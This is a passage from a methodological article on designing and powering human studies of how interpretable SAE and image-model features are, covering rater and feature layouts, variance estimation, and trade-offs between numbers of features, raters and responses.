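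Colleagues may not know the hypothesis, but they tend to share the authors' background. They will recognise a feature that responds to closing brackets in Python code, which many crowd workers would miss. If the explanations are meant for interpretability researchers, colleagues are the better sample. Their expertise biases the comparison only if it helps more with one method than the other, for instance because method A has more features about code.

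Using few raters also makes the comparison less precise. In the imagined study, the gap between A and B varies from rater to rater with a standard deviation of 4 points. This variation alone contributes a standard error of 2.8 points with two raters, but only 0.6 points with 50. Two raters are also too few to estimate how large the variation is.

### Who rates what

Once the researchers have chosen the populations, they decide which raters see which features under which method. Judd and colleagues classify these layouts by whether each pair of factors is crossed or nested. Features are crossed with method if the same features appear under both methods, and nested in method if each method has its own. Raters are crossed with method if each rater judges both methods, and nested in method if each judges only one. Raters and features can also be either crossed or nested relative to each other.

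The layout determines which sources of variation cancel out of the comparison. Two sources matter besides the four in the imagined study. Feature-by-method variance is how much the gap between methods varies from feature to feature. Rater-by-feature variance comes from particular pairings of rater and feature. For example, a keen angler may do unusually well on a feature about fishing. In the imagined study, this is included in the variation in single responses, but it can be large when people give opinions. Judd and colleagues cite a study by Hönekopp in which 31 people judged the attractiveness of 60 faces. Differences between judges accounted for 15% of the variance, differences between faces for 26%, and individual tastes for particular faces for 33%.

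A source of variation cancels if it affects both methods' averages equally. A rater's general skill cancels if the rater judges both methods, and a feature's general clarity cancels if the feature appears under both. The angler's advantage cancels only if the angler judges the fishing feature under both methods. Rater-by-method variance, feature-by-method variance and chance variation in single responses never cancel. (If each method has its own features, feature-by-method variance is simply part of the variation between features.)

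| Layout | Example | Variation between raters | Variation between features | Rater-by-feature variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | Every rater judges the same 20 features twice, once with descriptions and once with images | Cancels | Cancels | Cancels |
| Counterbalanced | Half the raters see features 1–10 with descriptions and 11–20 with images; the other half see the reverse | Cancels | Cancels | Stays |
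| Own features, shared raters | Every rater judges the same 10 features from SAE A and 10 from SAE B | Cancels | Stays | Stays |
| Shared features, separate raters | One group sees 20 features with descriptions; another group sees the same 20 with images | Stays | Cancels | Stays |
| Own features, separate raters | One group judges A's features; another judges B's | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| One rater per feature | Each rater gets 10 features from A and 10 from B that nobody else sees | Cancels | Stays | Stays |
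| Blocks | Each group of 10 raters shares 10 features from A and 10 from B; every group has different features | Cancels | Stays | Stays |

The fully crossed layout cancels the most variance, but it is often impractical. A rater who has read that a feature responds to ways of crossing a river will remember this when shown example images for the same feature. The counterbalanced layout avoids this problem because each rater sees each feature only once, but it leaves rater-by-feature variance in the comparison.

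When each SAE has its own features, as in the imagined study, every rater can still judge features from both SAEs. Differences in the raters' general skill then cancel out of the comparison, but differences in the clarity of the chosen features don't.

Using separate raters for each method adds differences in the raters' general skill to the error. If 25 of the 50 raters judge A and the other 25 judge B, the raters contribute a standard error of 1.5 points, compared with 0.6 points if all 50 judge both. Researchers may still prefer separate groups when a method takes a long time to learn, or when raters who saw both might guess what the study is comparing. They then need to assign raters to groups at random. If colleagues judged A in the spring and crowd workers judged B in the autumn, any difference between the two groups would look like a difference between the SAEs, and recruiting more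 raters wouldn't remove this bias.

When features have to differ between methods, using many more of them reduces the standard error. Suppose 50 raters give 20 responses each, for a total of 1,000. If they all judge the same 20 features, 10 from each SAE, the standard error is 5.9 points. If the researchers split the raters into five blocks of ten and give each block its own 20 features, there are 50 features from each SAE and the standard error falls to 3.4 points. If every rater gets different features, there are 500 from each SAE and the standard error falls to 2.6 points.

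Judd and colleagues state as a general result that, for the same number of responses per person, giving every participant different items is always more powerful than giving them all the same ones. Each feature could instead have its own group of raters who see only that feature, but Judd and colleagues advise against having the smaller sample for the factor that varies more. In the imagined study, features vary more than raters, so each rater should judge many features.

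If each feature gets only one response and the rater misses the intruder, nobody can tell whether the feature was unclear or the rater was unlucky. The study can still compare the two SAEs, but it can't identify which features are unclear or estimate how much features vary, and the next study will need that estimate. Blocks are a compromise, because ten people judge each feature.

Judd and colleagues say that researchers who use blocks should assign raters and features to them at random. If the blocks come ready-made, they are another random factor, and the study needs enough of them. This applies when each block takes its features from a different pair of dictionaries, one trained with each method. A study with five blocks then has a sample of five training runs per method.

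### Pairing by layer and site

Researchers often train SAEs on activations from several places in the same model. Each place is a layer and a site within it, such as the output of the attention component. Coherence may vary from place to place, so if A's features come mostly from places where coherence is high and B's from places where it is low, A will look better than it is.

Pairing by place prevents this. The researchers train both methods at the same places, take the same number of features from each method at each place, and compare A with B within each place. The overall clarity of a place then cancels out, just as a feature's clarity does when the feature appears under both methods. If differences between places make up a third of the variance between features, pairing reduces the error as much as having 50% more features would. Unlike matching features on how often they are active,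 pairing by place can't remove a real advantage of one method, because the researchers choose the places before either method produces any features.

The size of the gap between A and B may still vary from place to place. With six layers and two sites in each, the study has twelve gaps. If the claim is only about those twelve places, the researchers can treat the places as fixed. If it is meant to cover other layers too, the error has to include the spread of the twelve gaps. Each gap comes from a different pair of dictionaries, so the spread also includes random variation between training runs. A paired study therefore gets some of the benefit of repeated runs from SAEs the researchers were going to train anyway, as long as the runs don't share a seed. To tell whether a gap is unusually large because of the place or because of the run, the researchers would have to train more than one dictionary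 per method at the same place.

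## Choosing the difference to detect and estimating the variances

Some variation remains in the comparison under every layout, and a study has to be large enough to detect the difference between methods despite it. The required size depends on the smallest difference the study should detect, which researchers choose, and on the variances, which they estimate. A mistake in either can make the study much too small or much too large, because halving the difference quadruples the required sample, and so does doubling the standard deviation.

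### The smallest difference that matters

A study should be designed to detect the smallest difference that would change somebody's decision. Suppose SAE A takes twice as long to train as SAE B. An engineer might accept the longer training if raters found the intruder 5 percentage points more often with SAE A, but not if the improvement were only 1 point. The study then needs to detect a difference of 5 points but can miss a difference of 1.

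A difference in accuracy is easier to judge when it is roughly converted into a difference in the share of features that raters understand. If raters always answer correctly when they understand a feature and guess when they don't, and they understand a share $u$ of the features, their accuracy is $u + 0.2(1-u)$ in an intruder test with five examples and $u + 0.5(1-u)$ in a two-way forced choice. A difference of 5 percentage points then means that raters understand about 6 more features per hundred in the intruder test, and 10 more in the forced choice. These numbers are only a guide because raters also partly understand some features.

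It also helps to know how far apart existing methods are. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) scored 835 image models with an automated version of the forced-choice test, calibrated on human answers. The models' average scores ranged from about 80% to 91%. A study that can detect only differences of at least 10 percentage points could therefore distinguish the best of these models from the worst, but hardly any other pairs.

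The target difference can also be too small. In a forced-choice test, a raw difference of 3 points means little if the models' baselines differ by more than that, as Colin and colleagues found for two models.

Many researchers instead run a small pilot and plan for whatever difference it shows. In the imagined study, the true difference is 5 points, and a pilot in which 10 raters judge 10 features from each SAE has a standard error of 7.7 points. About one such pilot in four would show a difference of 10 points or more, and another one in four would show B ahead. Researchers who saw 10 points and planned for 80% power to detect that difference would have only 29% power to detect the true one. The problem would be worse if they went ahead only after pilots that showed at least 5 points, because those pilots would show 11 points on average.

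Published differences have a similar problem. They tend to be too large, because significant results are easier to publish and small studies reach significance only when they overestimate the difference. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* calls it bad practice to plan a study from them. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends calculating power for a range of possible differences, so that readers can see how far power falls if the true difference is smaller than hoped.

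Researchers should state the difference they want to detect in points. Many power calculators ask instead for Cohen's $d$, which is the difference divided by a standard deviation. Averaging responses reduces the standard deviation, so $d$ grows even though the difference stays the same. In the word-priming data with 1,020 participants, the same 16-millisecond effect had a $d$ of 0.09 for single responses, 0.87 for participants' averages and 1.24 for words' averages.

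### How one study chose 84 features per model

Power analyses are rare in this kind of work. Card and colleagues found only one among the 86 papers with relevant human evaluations that they surveyed. Zimmermann and colleagues published a detailed one with their 2023 study of whether larger image models, or models trained on more data, have features that are easier to interpret. They compared nine models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. The features were channels and neurons. The researchers chose each feature by picking a layer at random and then a feature within it, so that wide layers would not dominate the sample.

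In their pilot, the first authors and other lab members judged features from GoogLeNet and from a version of ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial images. Average accuracy differed by 10 points, with a standard deviation of 15 points, so $d$ was 0.67. The researchers chose the same 10-point difference as their target because they considered it practically relevant.

They then set two strict requirements, a power of 95% and a significance level of 1%. They chose 1% so that they could run up to five tests and keep the overall rate of false positives at 5%. They planned for a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the features of both models together and checks whether one model's features tend to rank higher. Unlike a t-test, it doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve, and their scores would mostly lie between 50% and 100%.

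With these requirements, the multiplier of 2.8 becomes 2.58 + 1.64, or 4.22. The number of features needed from each model is roughly

$$2 \times \left(\frac{4.22 \times 0.15}{0.10}\right)^2 = 80$$

The Mann-Whitney test needs a few more features than this formula gives, and the researchers' software returned 86.

They wanted to measure each feature's accuracy with a standard deviation of at most 10 percentage points and chose to collect 30 responses per feature. Even a feature with 50% accuracy, where chance variation is largest, needs only 25. To keep raters attentive, they limited each to 40 real trials. With 86 features they would have needed 64.5 raters, so they reduced the number of features to 84, which requires exactly 63.

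The researchers recruited a separate group of 63 raters for each model through Amazon Mechanical Turk. For seven of the models, they recruited another 63 to judge features from synthetic images, which an algorithm had generated to activate the feature strongly. The study, which also included some harder versions of the task, collected 133,310 responses from more than 1,900 people, covered 767 features, and cost about $12,000. Only 76,000 responses passed all the quality checks. At that rate, a study that needs 63 usable raters has to recruit about 110.

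Few pairs of models differed significantly, and no newer model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. With synthetic images, the robust ResNet-50 did significantly better than every other model except GoogLeNet, from which it had differed by 10 points in the pilot. The paper concludes that the models did not differ in any practically relevant way.

How strongly the data support this depends on how small a difference the study could detect. With a standard deviation of 15 points and 84 features per model, the standard error of the difference between two models' means is $0.15\sqrt{2/84}$, or 2.3 points.

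| Requirement | Multiplier | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 80% power at the 5% level | 2.80 | 6.5 points |
| 80% power at the 0.14% level | 4.04 | 9.3 points |
| 95% power at the 1% level | 4.22 | 9.8 points |

The middle row matters because nine models form 36 pairs, many more than the five tests in the plan. The researchers used the Holm correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, or 0.14% for 36 tests. The threshold then rises with each larger p-value.

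The study therefore had high power to detect differences of 10 points, so their absence is informative. But its power to detect a true difference of 3 points, the observed gap between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, was only about 25%, even without the correction. Detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power at the 5% level requires 2 × (2.8 × 0.15/0.03)², or about 390 features from each model. At 30 responses per feature and 40 trials per rater, that means about 290 raters per model.

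### The missing raters

These calculations account for variation from the choice of features and chance variation in single responses, but not for differences between raters. Differences in skill cancelled out in the pilot because the same people judged both models, but they did not cancel out in the main study.

The imagined study's variances for general skill and for the rater-by-method term give an idea of the size of this error. With those values, two separate groups of 63 would add a standard error of

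$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times (0.0025 + 0.0004)}{63}} = 0.0096$$

or 1.0 point. Combined with the 2.3 points from the features, the standard error is 2.5. The minimum detectable difference rises from 6.5 points to 7.0, and a test that ignores the raters gives false positives 7% of the time instead of 5%. If crowdworkers differ twice as much in general skill, the minimum detectable difference is 8.2 points and the false positive rate is 12%.

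The omission had a limited effect because 63 raters is a large group. With 10 raters per model, the raters would add 2.4 points of standard error, as much as the 84 features do. Correcting the omission also raises the planned sample for detecting a 3-point difference from 390 features and 290 raters per model to about 460 features and 345 raters per model.

### Separating features from response noise

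The pilot's standard deviation of 15 points reflects both real differences in clarity between features and some error in each feature's score, which is based on a limited number of responses. Collecting more responses per feature reduces only the error, so a planner needs to know how much each source contributes.

For $k$ responses per feature, the true between-feature variance is approximately

$$\sigma^2_{\text{features}} \approx s^2 - \text{average of } \frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{k-1}$$

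where $\hat p$ is a feature's measured accuracy and $s$ is the standard deviation of these accuracies. If average accuracy is 80% and $s$ is 0.15, the average of $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is 0.1375. With 30 responses per feature, the noise is 0.1375/29, or 0.0047. Subtracting this from 0.0225 leaves 0.0178, so the true standard deviation is about 0.13.

The paper gives the 0.15 without the number of responses per feature in the pilot, and the answer depends heavily on it:

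| Responses per feature in the pilot | True standard deviation between features |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0 |

Features that were all equally clear would still show a spread of 0.15 if each had seven responses. A planner who treated that spread as real differences in clarity would use far more features than necessary.

If 0.13 is right, adding responses per feature helps much less than adding features. Doubling the responses per feature from 30 to 60 in the 2023 study would have lowered the minimum detectable difference from 6.5 points to 6.1. Doubling the number of features instead, with the same total number of responses, would have lowered it to 4.6. In a pilot with 80 features and 10 trials per feature, Colin and colleagues also found that a stable score for a whole model depended more on the number of features than on repeated trials.

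A later use of the 2023 data offers a rough check on the 0.13. To find out how closely an automated score could match the human scores of single features, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel simulated about 30 right-or-wrong answers per feature and estimated a maximum correlation of 0.82. Squaring this gives 0.67, so about two thirds of the variance in such scores would be real differences between features and the rest would be noise. At 80% accuracy and 30 responses, this implies a true standard deviation of 0.10. The simulation treats all raters as identical and the measured scores as the true ones, and it pools models and tasks of different difficulty. Still, it suggests that the imagined study's 0.12 is reasonable for this kind of test.

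The variance may also differ between methods. In the automated scores, most models had a single cluster of features with a tail towards low scores, but the most variable models had a second cluster just above chance. Researchers should therefore estimate each method's variance separately and, if they take equal numbers of features from both, use the average of the two variances to plan the study.

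### Fitting all the variances at once

Subtraction works for one source of variation at a time. A mixed model separates all of them, provided the data have one row per response, with columns for the rater, the feature, the method and whether the answer was right. In the R package lme4, which *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* explains with worked examples, the model for two SAEs with their own features is a single line:

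`correct ~ method + (method | rater) + (1 | feature)`

The term `(method | rater)` lets raters differ in general skill and in how much their accuracy changes between methods, and `(1 | feature)` lets features differ in clarity. If the same features appear under both methods, the feature term becomes `(method | feature)`. A linear model of right-or-wrong answers is crude, but it gives the variances in points of accuracy, the units needed for planning.

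The estimated standard deviations depend on how the researchers code the method. If they code A as +1 and B as −1, as in the imagined study, the rater-by-method standard deviation measures how much half the gap between methods varies across raters. Coding A as 1 and B as 0 makes it twice as large, because it then measures variation in the whole gap, and the standard deviation between raters describes their skill on B alone. Anyone who borrows a value from another study has to check which coding it used.

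Public data can replace part of a pilot. The first release of the 2023 study's data, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), has more than 69,000 individual responses that passed the quality checks, and a separate file with the rest. A planner can use the responses that passed to estimate how much features and raters vary in a forced-choice test. The model also needs a term for the set of images, because three people answered each set and all three are likely to get it wrong if its images are unusually hard.

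Because each person judged only one model, the data can't show whether a high scorer was good at the task in general or good with that model. Estimating the rater-by-method variance therefore requires a pilot in which the same people judge both methods.

Such a pilot has to be fairly large, because standard deviations estimated from a few raters or features are very uncertain. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for estimated standard deviations of 5 points between raters and 12 points between features, assuming normal distributions and enough trials to measure each rater or feature perfectly.

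| Number of raters or features | Interval for raters (estimate 5 points) | Interval for features (estimate 12 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 to 14.4 | 7.2 to 34.5 |
| 10 | 3.4 to 9.1 | 8.3 to 21.9 |
| 20 | 3.8 to 7.3 | 9.1 to 17.5 |
| 50 | 4.2 to 6.2 | 10.0 to 15.0 |
| 100 | 4.4 to 5.8 | 10.5 to 13.9 |

Estimates from real pilots are worse. After 40 trials, a rater's score has a chance error of about 6 points, which is more than the true spread of 5 points between raters. With 10 such raters, the estimated variation between raters would be zero in about one pilot in five. The rater-by-method variation is even smaller, and its estimate would be zero in nearly half of these pilots.

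A variance estimate of zero usually means that the data set was too small to measure a small variance. In the tutorial's smaller data set, with 40 people and 120 words, the estimated variation of the priming effect across words was exactly zero, while in the data set with 1,020 people and 420 words it was small but positive. A planner who enters zero for the rater-by-method term assumes that the difference between methods is the same for every rater, so that a few raters can represent everyone.

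A study can have less power than planned even when the variances come from a large data set. For 40 participants, a standard formula using the variances of the larger data set gave 96 words as enough for 80% power, after an allowance for lost trials. But when experiments were simulated from samples of 40 people and 100 words drawn from the same data, the average power was 70%. The tutorial suggests that the formula may be unreliable when some of the variances are very small compared with the noise in single responses.

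### Borrowing variances from text generation

Ratings of machine-written text are a second source of estimates. Card and colleagues fitted mixed models to six data sets, in each of which 15 to 176 people rated the output of language systems. They converted all ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and chose two sets of standard deviations to represent low-variance and high-variance studies. An item in these studies is an input, such as a sentence to translate, for which each system produces its own text.

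| Source of variation | Low variance | High variance | Imagined study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Rater-by-method | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Between items or features | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Item-by-method | 0.13 | 0.14 | Part of the 0.12 |
| Single responses | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Items hardly differ in their overall ratings, but the gap between systems varies a lot from item to item. This makes sense for generated text, because a system can answer one prompt well and the next badly. Two SAEs with their own features share no items, so neither row is a direct estimate of between-feature variance, even though 0.13 is close to 0.12.

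The values for single responses transfer worst. An answer in an intruder test is either right or wrong, so it is much noisier than a rating on a scale, which can be nearly right. Using 0.16 for an intruder test would understate the variance of a response by a factor of more than five. A planner can calculate this variance from the expected accuracy and the other variances instead of borrowing it.

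A study that asks people to *rate* coherence is closer to these data, but the values vary widely even among the six data sets. The standard deviation of single ratings ranged from 0.12 for machine translation to 0.26 for summaries, nearly a fivefold difference in variance. Card and colleagues chose the data sets because they were available and treated the ratings as normally distributed, which they call an imperfect assumption. They warn readers not to copy the values blindly.

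Their high value for the rater-by-method term is still a useful warning. The imagined study assumes 0.02, which adds 0.6 points of standard error with 50 raters. If coherence ratings had a value of 0.11 on the same scale, the term would add 3.1 points with 50 raters, and no number of features could bring the minimum detectable difference below 8.7 points. A planner who intends to use a rating scale should repeat the calculation with several values between 0.02 and 0.11 before fixing the number of raters.

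## Calculating the numbers of features, raters and responses

Once researchers have chosen a target difference and estimated the variances, they can calculate the power of any design from its numbers of features, raters and responses. The calculations for the imagined study use the true difference of 5 points as the target, along with the assumed variances.

### The error of the comparison

Suppose that the two SAEs have equal numbers of features, with none in common, and that every rater gives half of their responses to each SAE. Let $q$ be the total number of features, $p$ the number of raters and $N$ the total number of responses. The formula is simplest for *half* the difference between the SAEs, because the rater-by-method variance is already on that scale.

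SAE A's average covers $q/2$ features, so the choice of features gives it a variance of $\sigma^2_F/(q/2)$, where $\sigma^2_F$ is the between-feature variance. B's average has the same variance. The difference between them therefore has a variance of $4\sigma^2_F/q$, and half the difference has a quarter of that, or $\sigma^2_F/q$. The same steps turn the residual variance $\sigma^2_E$ into $\sigma^2_E/N$. Each rater contributes one half-gap between A and B, so averaging over raters leaves $\sigma^2_{RM}/p$, where $\sigma^2_{RM}$ is the rater-by-method variance. Raters' general skill cancels. The total is

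$$\text{variance of half the difference} = \frac{\sigma^2_F}{q} + \frac{\sigma^2_{RM}}{p} + \frac{\sigma^2_E}{N}$$

Dividing half the true difference by the square root of this variance gives the noncentrality parameter, which is roughly the average test statistic that a study of this design would produce. Judd and colleagues list it for every layout of raters, items and conditions, and the formula above covers three of those layouts. If every rater judges every feature, $N$ is $pq$. If the researchers split raters and features into $r$ blocks, $N$ is $pq/r$. If every rater gets different features, each feature has one response and $N$ is $q$.

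When both methods share the same features, as in a comparison of two ways of explaining them, a feature's general clarity cancels too. The between-feature variance drops out of the formula, and the feature-by-method variance takes its place:

$$\text{variance of half the difference} = \frac{\sigma^2_{FM}}{q} + \frac{\sigma^2_{RM}}{p} + \frac{\sigma^2_E}{N}$$

Comparisons with the same numbers of features, raters and responses can differ greatly in power. With 60 features, 20 raters and 1,200 responses, a comparison of two SAEs has a power of 25%. With the same numbers, a counterbalanced comparison of two explanations has a power of 54% if the gap between the explanations varies across features with a standard deviation of 4 points, and 43% if the standard deviation is 12 points.

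### Twice the raters or twice the features

The 25% comes from a study in which 20 raters each judge 30 features from A and 30 from B. The variance of half the difference is

$$\frac{0.0144}{60} + \frac{0.0004}{20} + \frac{0.1427}{1200} = 0.00038$$

The square root of the variance is 0.0195. Half the true difference is 0.025, which is 1.28 times as large. When divided by 0.0195, the estimates follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1.28 and a standard deviation of 1, so 25% of them exceed 1.96.

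| Design | Features in total | Responses | Standard error of the difference | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 raters judge all features | 60 | 1,200 | 3.9 points | 25% |
| Twice the raters | 60 | 2,400 | 3.5 points | 30% |
| Twice the features, and all raters judge all of them | 120 | 2,400 | 2.8 points | 42% |
| Twice the features, and each rater judges half of them | 120 | 1,200 | 3.2 points | 34% |

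The design in the last row uses no more responses than the first. It has 10 responses per feature instead of 20, but it gains more power than hiring 20 more people would add. In the first design, the choice of features accounts for 63% of the variance, single responses for 31% and the rater-by-method term for only 5%, so adding features reduces the largest source of variance.

These figures use the threshold of 1.96, which is slightly too low for small samples. Judd and colleagues use a t-distribution, whose threshold depends on how many features and raters the study has. This lowers the first design's power from 25% to 24%. Their web application does the calculation for all their layouts.

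### Designs with 80% power

For 80% power, half the true difference has to be 2.8 times its standard error. Putting the assumed values into the formula and rearranging it gives a condition that is easy to check by hand:

$$\frac{181}{q} + \frac{5}{p} + \frac{1792}{N} \le 1$$

Each numerator is the minimum the study would need even if the other two counts were unlimited. A study with 60 features is too small, because 181/60 alone is about 3. A study with 600 features, 50 raters and 3,000 responses is just large enough, because 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.60 = 1. Detecting a difference of 10 points instead of 5 divides all three minimums by four, and detecting 2.5 points multiplies them by four. The minimums are also proportional to the variances. If the standard deviation between features were 18 points instead of 12, the study would need at least 407 features instead of 181.

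The minimum of five raters is the least realistic of the three. With so few people, the threshold for significance rises well above 1.96 standard errors.

The table lists designs that reach 80% power when each rater does 60 trials, half of them on each SAE.

| Features in total | Responses per feature | Raters | Responses in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 110 | 365 | 21,900 |
| 300 | 18 | 88 | 5,280 |
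| 400 | 10 | 64 | 3,840 |
| 600 | 5 | 50 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 43 | 2,580 |
| 2,280 | 1 | 38 | 2,280 |

Going from 200 features to 400 saves more than 18,000 responses, but going from 1,000 to 2,280 saves only 300, because by then most of the error comes from individual responses, and the study needs many of those however many features it uses.

### Why more raters may never be enough

If the number of features is fixed, adding raters and responses shrinks two of the three terms in the formula towards zero but leaves $\sigma^2_F/q$ unchanged, so power rises towards a limit below 100%. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments...* (Westfall, Kenny and Judd, 2014) showed that this is typical of designs where everyone responds to the same items, and that the limit can be low.

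| Features in total | Power with 50 raters | Power with unlimited raters |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 60 | 31% | 36% |
| 100 | 46% | 55% |
| 200 | 73% | 84% |
| 400 | 94% | 99% |

With 20 features, adding raters beyond the first 50 increases power very little. Judd and colleagues plot cases in which power never becomes adequate, however many participants are added, although they write that many researchers expect it to. By their formula, a study with 8 items that account for 30% of the variance has at most about 20% power to detect a medium-sized difference, however many participants it has. Small samples of items are common. In a meta-analysis they cite of research on judging deception, the average study had 80 participants and 12 items.

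The ceiling also matters for replications. Repeating a 60-feature study with 200 raters instead of 20 raises the power only from 25% to 35%. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (Westfall, Judd and Kenny, 2015) argues that a replication should use new items as well as new participants, and that it often needs more items than the original study to reach high power.

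When every rater gets different features, adding raters also adds features, so it can keep increasing power. Adding trials per rater can increase power only up to a limit, because the gap between A and B differs between raters. With ten raters, this variation would limit power no matter how many features they judged.

### How many responses per feature, and how many trials per rater

The cheapest design depends on the cost of adding a feature. If a computer selects features and prepares their examples, an extra feature adds almost nothing to the cost, and the cheapest design collects one or two responses per feature. If someone has to inspect each feature before raters see it, collecting more responses per feature is worthwhile.

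Let $c_F$ be the cost of preparing a feature, $c_R$ the cost of a response, $k$ the number of responses per feature and $t$ the number of trials per rater. The study costs $q(c_F + k c_R)$, and the variance of half the difference is

$$\frac{1}{q}\left(\sigma^2_F + \frac{\sigma^2_E + t\,\sigma^2_{RM}}{k}\right)$$

Multiplying the two gives the cost of a given precision, in which $q$ cancels. This product is smallest when

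$$k = \sqrt{\frac{c_F}{c_R} \times \frac{\sigma^2_E + t\,\sigma^2_{RM}}{\sigma^2_F}}$$

With 60 trials per rater and the assumed variances, the second fraction is 11.6, so $k$ is 3.4 times the square root of the cost ratio. If a feature costs as much as a response, the best number of responses per feature is 3 or 4. Any number from 2 to 6 keeps the total cost within about 6% of the minimum, while 30 would more than double it.

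Colin and colleagues paid each participant $2.95 for about 35 responses, or about 8 cents per response. If a researcher who earns $50 an hour spends one minute checking each feature, each feature costs as much as ten responses, and the best number of responses per feature rises to about 11. The study would then need about 375 features and 4,000 responses.

A similar formula gives the best number of trials per rater for a fixed set of features. If $c_P$ is the cost of recruiting and training one person,

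$$t = \sqrt{\frac{c_P}{c_R} \times \frac{\sigma^2_E}{\sigma^2_{RM}}}$$

which is about 19 times the square root of the cost ratio. Each of Colin and colleagues' participants did six practice trials and four trials that only checked attention. If these ten trials are the whole cost of adding a person, the best number is 60. Again the exact choice hardly matters, since 30 or 120 trials would raise the cost of a given precision by about 6%. A planner who worries about fatigue can therefore follow Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, who stopped at 40.

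Rouder and Haaf (2018), in *Power, Dominance, and Constraint*, show that spreading a fixed total number of trials over more people always increases power. The gain is small if single trials vary much more than people's true effects do, which they expect to be common because many effects go in the same direction for everyone. In the imagined study, the effect goes in the same direction for most raters, but about one in ten would do better on B. If raters give 3,000 responses on 600 features, the power is 82% with 100 raters, 80% with 50, 76% with 25 and 66% with ten, who would each have to give 300 responses.

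All these calculations assume that people respond in the same way at the start and end of a session. In *How Many Participants?*, Jeff Miller (2023) tested what happens with real people by drawing thousands of small virtual experiments from eight large data sets of response times, using only each person's first few trials. One data set contained a large difference in speed between words and non-words. With a very strict significance threshold, experiments with 10 people and 20 trials per condition detected this difference 11.5% of the time, while those with 20 people and 10 trials detected it 57.8% of the time. Part of the reason was that the difference shrank by about half after 100 trials. Another effect grew with practice and was close to zero in people's first two trials. Of the 19 effects in the data sets, 14 were easier to detect with more people and fewer trials, four showed little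 difference, and one was easier to detect with fewer people and more trials.

With practice, raters in an intruder test may also learn which kinds of features to expect, and this might help them more with one SAE than the other. A pilot can check for this by comparing the difference between methods in the first half of the session with the difference in the second half.

### When raters are the bottleneck

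Features limit the imagined study because they vary much more than raters' gaps do. Ratings of machine-written text can have the opposite problem. In the high-variance setting of Card and colleagues, the standard deviation of the gap between two systems is 0.11 across raters and 0.14 across items, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that of single ratings is 0.26. If each rater scores both systems' texts for every item, the squared standard error of the difference is

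$$\frac{0.0121}{p} + \frac{0.0196}{q} + \frac{2 \times 0.0676}{pq}$$

This treats 0.11 as the spread of the whole gap, which fits the power Card and colleagues found in their simulations. The imagined study uses the half-gap, whose spread is then 0.055. With unlimited items, the smallest difference that 50 such raters could detect with 80% power is 4.4 points, about half what it would be if 0.11 were the spread of the half-gap.

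The most common design in their survey had 3 raters and 100 items. For a true difference of 10 points, its power is 31%:

| Raters | Items | Ratings | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 600 | 31% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 35% |
| 13 | 100 | 2,600 | 81% |
| 30 | 100 | 6,000 | 98% |

Using ten times as many raters increases power by 67 percentage points, whereas using ten times as many items increases it by only 4. The figures for three raters also overstate power, because with so few raters the threshold for significance is far above 1.96 standard errors. Card and colleagues therefore recommend more raters per item.

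These variances differ from those of the imagined study because both systems respond to the same inputs, so an item's general quality cancels out, and because people disagree more about which system is better. A comparison in which raters score the coherence of shared features might have variances like these, but an intruder test on two SAEs probably would not. Judd and colleagues give a rule for both cases. When everyone judges the same items, it helps most to enlarge the sample whose variance is larger, or the smaller sample if the variances are about equal. For example, with samples of 300 and 10, ten more would double the smaller sample but hardly change the larger one.

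### A design with many features and few responses

Colin and colleagues compared six image models using many features with few responses each. In the main task, raters clicked where they expected a feature to be active, and each model had 1,677 trials. That is an average of 1.3 responses per feature for ViT-B, which had the most distinct features, and 3.1 for CLIP, which had the fewest. The design is close to the bottom rows of the table of designs with 80% power.

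The researchers collected more responses per feature in the other task, in which people described features in words. One of the scores was how much different people's descriptions of the same feature agreed. This can't be measured from a single description, so they collected about three for each of roughly 300 features per model. To cover the full range of clarity, they sorted the features into ten groups by their score in the clicking task and drew about 30 from each.

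They decided to favour breadth after a pilot with 80 neurons from the model DINOv2. They used the average score across all the pilot data, 0.5555, as the reference. They simulated smaller studies by drawing 200 random subsets of the data for each of six designs. "Breadth" designs used fewer neurons but kept all the data for each, while "depth" designs used fewer images and trials per neuron.

| Design | Responses | Standard deviation of the score |
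|---|---|---|
| 10 neurons, all their data | 100 | 0.0291 |
| 30 neurons, all their data | 300 | 0.0142 |
| 60 neurons, all their data | 600 | 0.0057 |
| 1 image per neuron, 1 trial | 80 | 0.0376 |
| 1 image per neuron, 3 trials | 240 | 0.0278 |
| 10 images per neuron, 1 trial each | 800 | 0.0083 |

The paper presents this as a comparison under a fixed budget, but the designs used different numbers of responses. The counts for the breadth designs are based on the 10 responses per neuron that the paper gives for the pilot. The true counts may be higher, since one depth design has three trials on a single image. If each of ten images had three trials, the breadth designs used 300, 900 and 1,800 responses. The paper's main example compares a breadth design with 30 neurons to a depth design with three trials on one image. The breadth design had a quarter more responses than the depth design if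 there were 10 per neuron, or nearly four times as many if there were 30.

The standard deviations for the breadth designs are also too small to describe a real study. A random 60 of the 80 neurons always includes three quarters of them, so its average can't be far from the average of all 80. Drawing $n$ neurons out of 80 without replacement multiplies the standard error by

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{n}{80}}$$

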